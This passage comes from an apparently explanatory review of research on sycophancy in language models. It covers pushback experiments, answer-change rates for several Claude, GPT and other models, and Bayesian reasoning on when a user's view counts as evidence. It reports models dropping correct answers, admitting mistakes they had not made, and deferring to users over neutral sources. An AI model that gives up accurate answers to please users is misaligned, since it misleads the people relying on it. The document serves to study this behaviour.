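A paraphrase doesn't indicate which answer the user wants. Some of Faghih and colleagues' rewordings sounded more polite or more confident, but none supported a particular answer. A model that tracks approval is therefore no more likely to change its answer than one that tracks truth, so a paraphrase test does little to distinguish them. A model could answer "Canberra" to eight wordings of a question about Australia's capital, then switch to "Sydney" when the user claimed to be sure of it. Adding the user's opinion, identity or insistence to the prompt tests more directly whether a model tracks approval.

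*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of pushback on 11 recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. Control conversations left out the user's line but were otherwise identical. The effect of the line is the difference in how often the model changed its answer with and without it.

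The control matters because models also change their answers when nobody objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time in part of the arithmetic test, and anyone who simply counted changed answers would have wrongly attributed these changes to pressure.

Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering an alternative. The table shows their effects, in percentage points, on judgements about 240 everyday moral situations.

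| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings from the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A model can therefore look sycophantic on one test and firm on the other. Both kinds of line had much larger effects on questions where the model's answers were already close to evenly split.

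The researchers didn't treat any moral judgement as correct, so these figures show how much the judgements changed, not whether they were wrong. In their arithmetic test, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. In Sharma and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test, Claude 1.3 nearly always admitted to mistakes it hadn't made, but the test measured change in only one direction.

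*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measures how often pushback changes right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones. A small Qwen model switched to a wrong answer on 41.8% of the questions it had got right, but corrected only 12.5% of its errors. For a small Llama model, the rates were 43.1% and 14.0%. Some of this difference is expected, since a model that drops a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

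*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the rate of changing right answers to wrong ones and the rate of changing wrong answers to right ones became about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates can still lower accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and both rates are 30%, it loses 24 right answers and gains 6.

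Dies and colleagues had their 12 tuned models judge a statement true or false and then respond to three challenges in a row from a disagreeing user. They compared pairs of statements that differed in stability but had nearly the same probability of being true according to the probe. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer swung more for the less stable statement.

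The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero. The measure also counts a rise in support as movement, so it doesn't show how often the models gave in. Stability across statements therefore helps a little in predicting how a belief will hold up under pushback, but it can't replace a test in which a user disagrees with the model.

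### When a user's view is evidence

Not every change of answer under pushback is a failure, because a user's view can be evidence. How much weight it deserves depends on the alternatives. Suppose a question has ten options and a user picks the right one only 30% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other nine. The user is then

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70/9} \approx 3.9$$

times as likely to name an option if it is right as if it is wrong. A model that gave 60% to its own answer and 20% to the user's should now consider the user's more likely.

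A user's suggestion deserves much less weight when it is a popular misconception. If 90% of users name an option when it is right, but 60% also name it when the model's answer is right, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The odds in favour of the model's answer then fall from 3:1 to 2:1, so the model should keep its answer.

Insistence deserves less weight still, because a user who was wrong the first time would probably repeat the same claim. In the earlier example with two options, one objection from a user who is right 70% of the time should lower a model's confidence only from 95% to 89%. If the model treated four objections from the same user as independent evidence, the odds would fall from 19 to

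$$19 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^4 \approx 0.64$$

and it would give up an answer it had good reason to keep. An objection that includes an argument is different, because the argument can be new evidence. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which challenges correct answers with a coherent argument for a wrong option.

*BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring sycophancy by asking a model for its probabilities before and after a piece of evidence and comparing the change with what Bayes' rule prescribes. This requires no answer key, but a model could pass if it greatly overestimated how reliable users are.

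Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of what researchers call sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user too much weight. They gave MMLU-Pro questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), adding a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

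The researchers also told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models adjust their answers to please whoever reads them. It is weaker evidence against approval-tracking in general, because preference tuning could have taught a model to defer to users out of habit, even when they won't see the answer. The instructions in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any effort to please.

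A model may also resist users because it rarely changes its answers, whatever the source. In a further test, half the claims supported a right answer to a question the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced both kinds of change.

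*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures resistance to unsupported suggestions separately from response to evidence. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the others, the model receives real evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. A good model should resist the unsupported suggestion and accept the evidence in both forms.

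The clearest sign that models favor users comes from tests that change only who presents the evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The difference could come from a tendency to seek the user's approval, or from treating the user as better informed about the question than a stranger.
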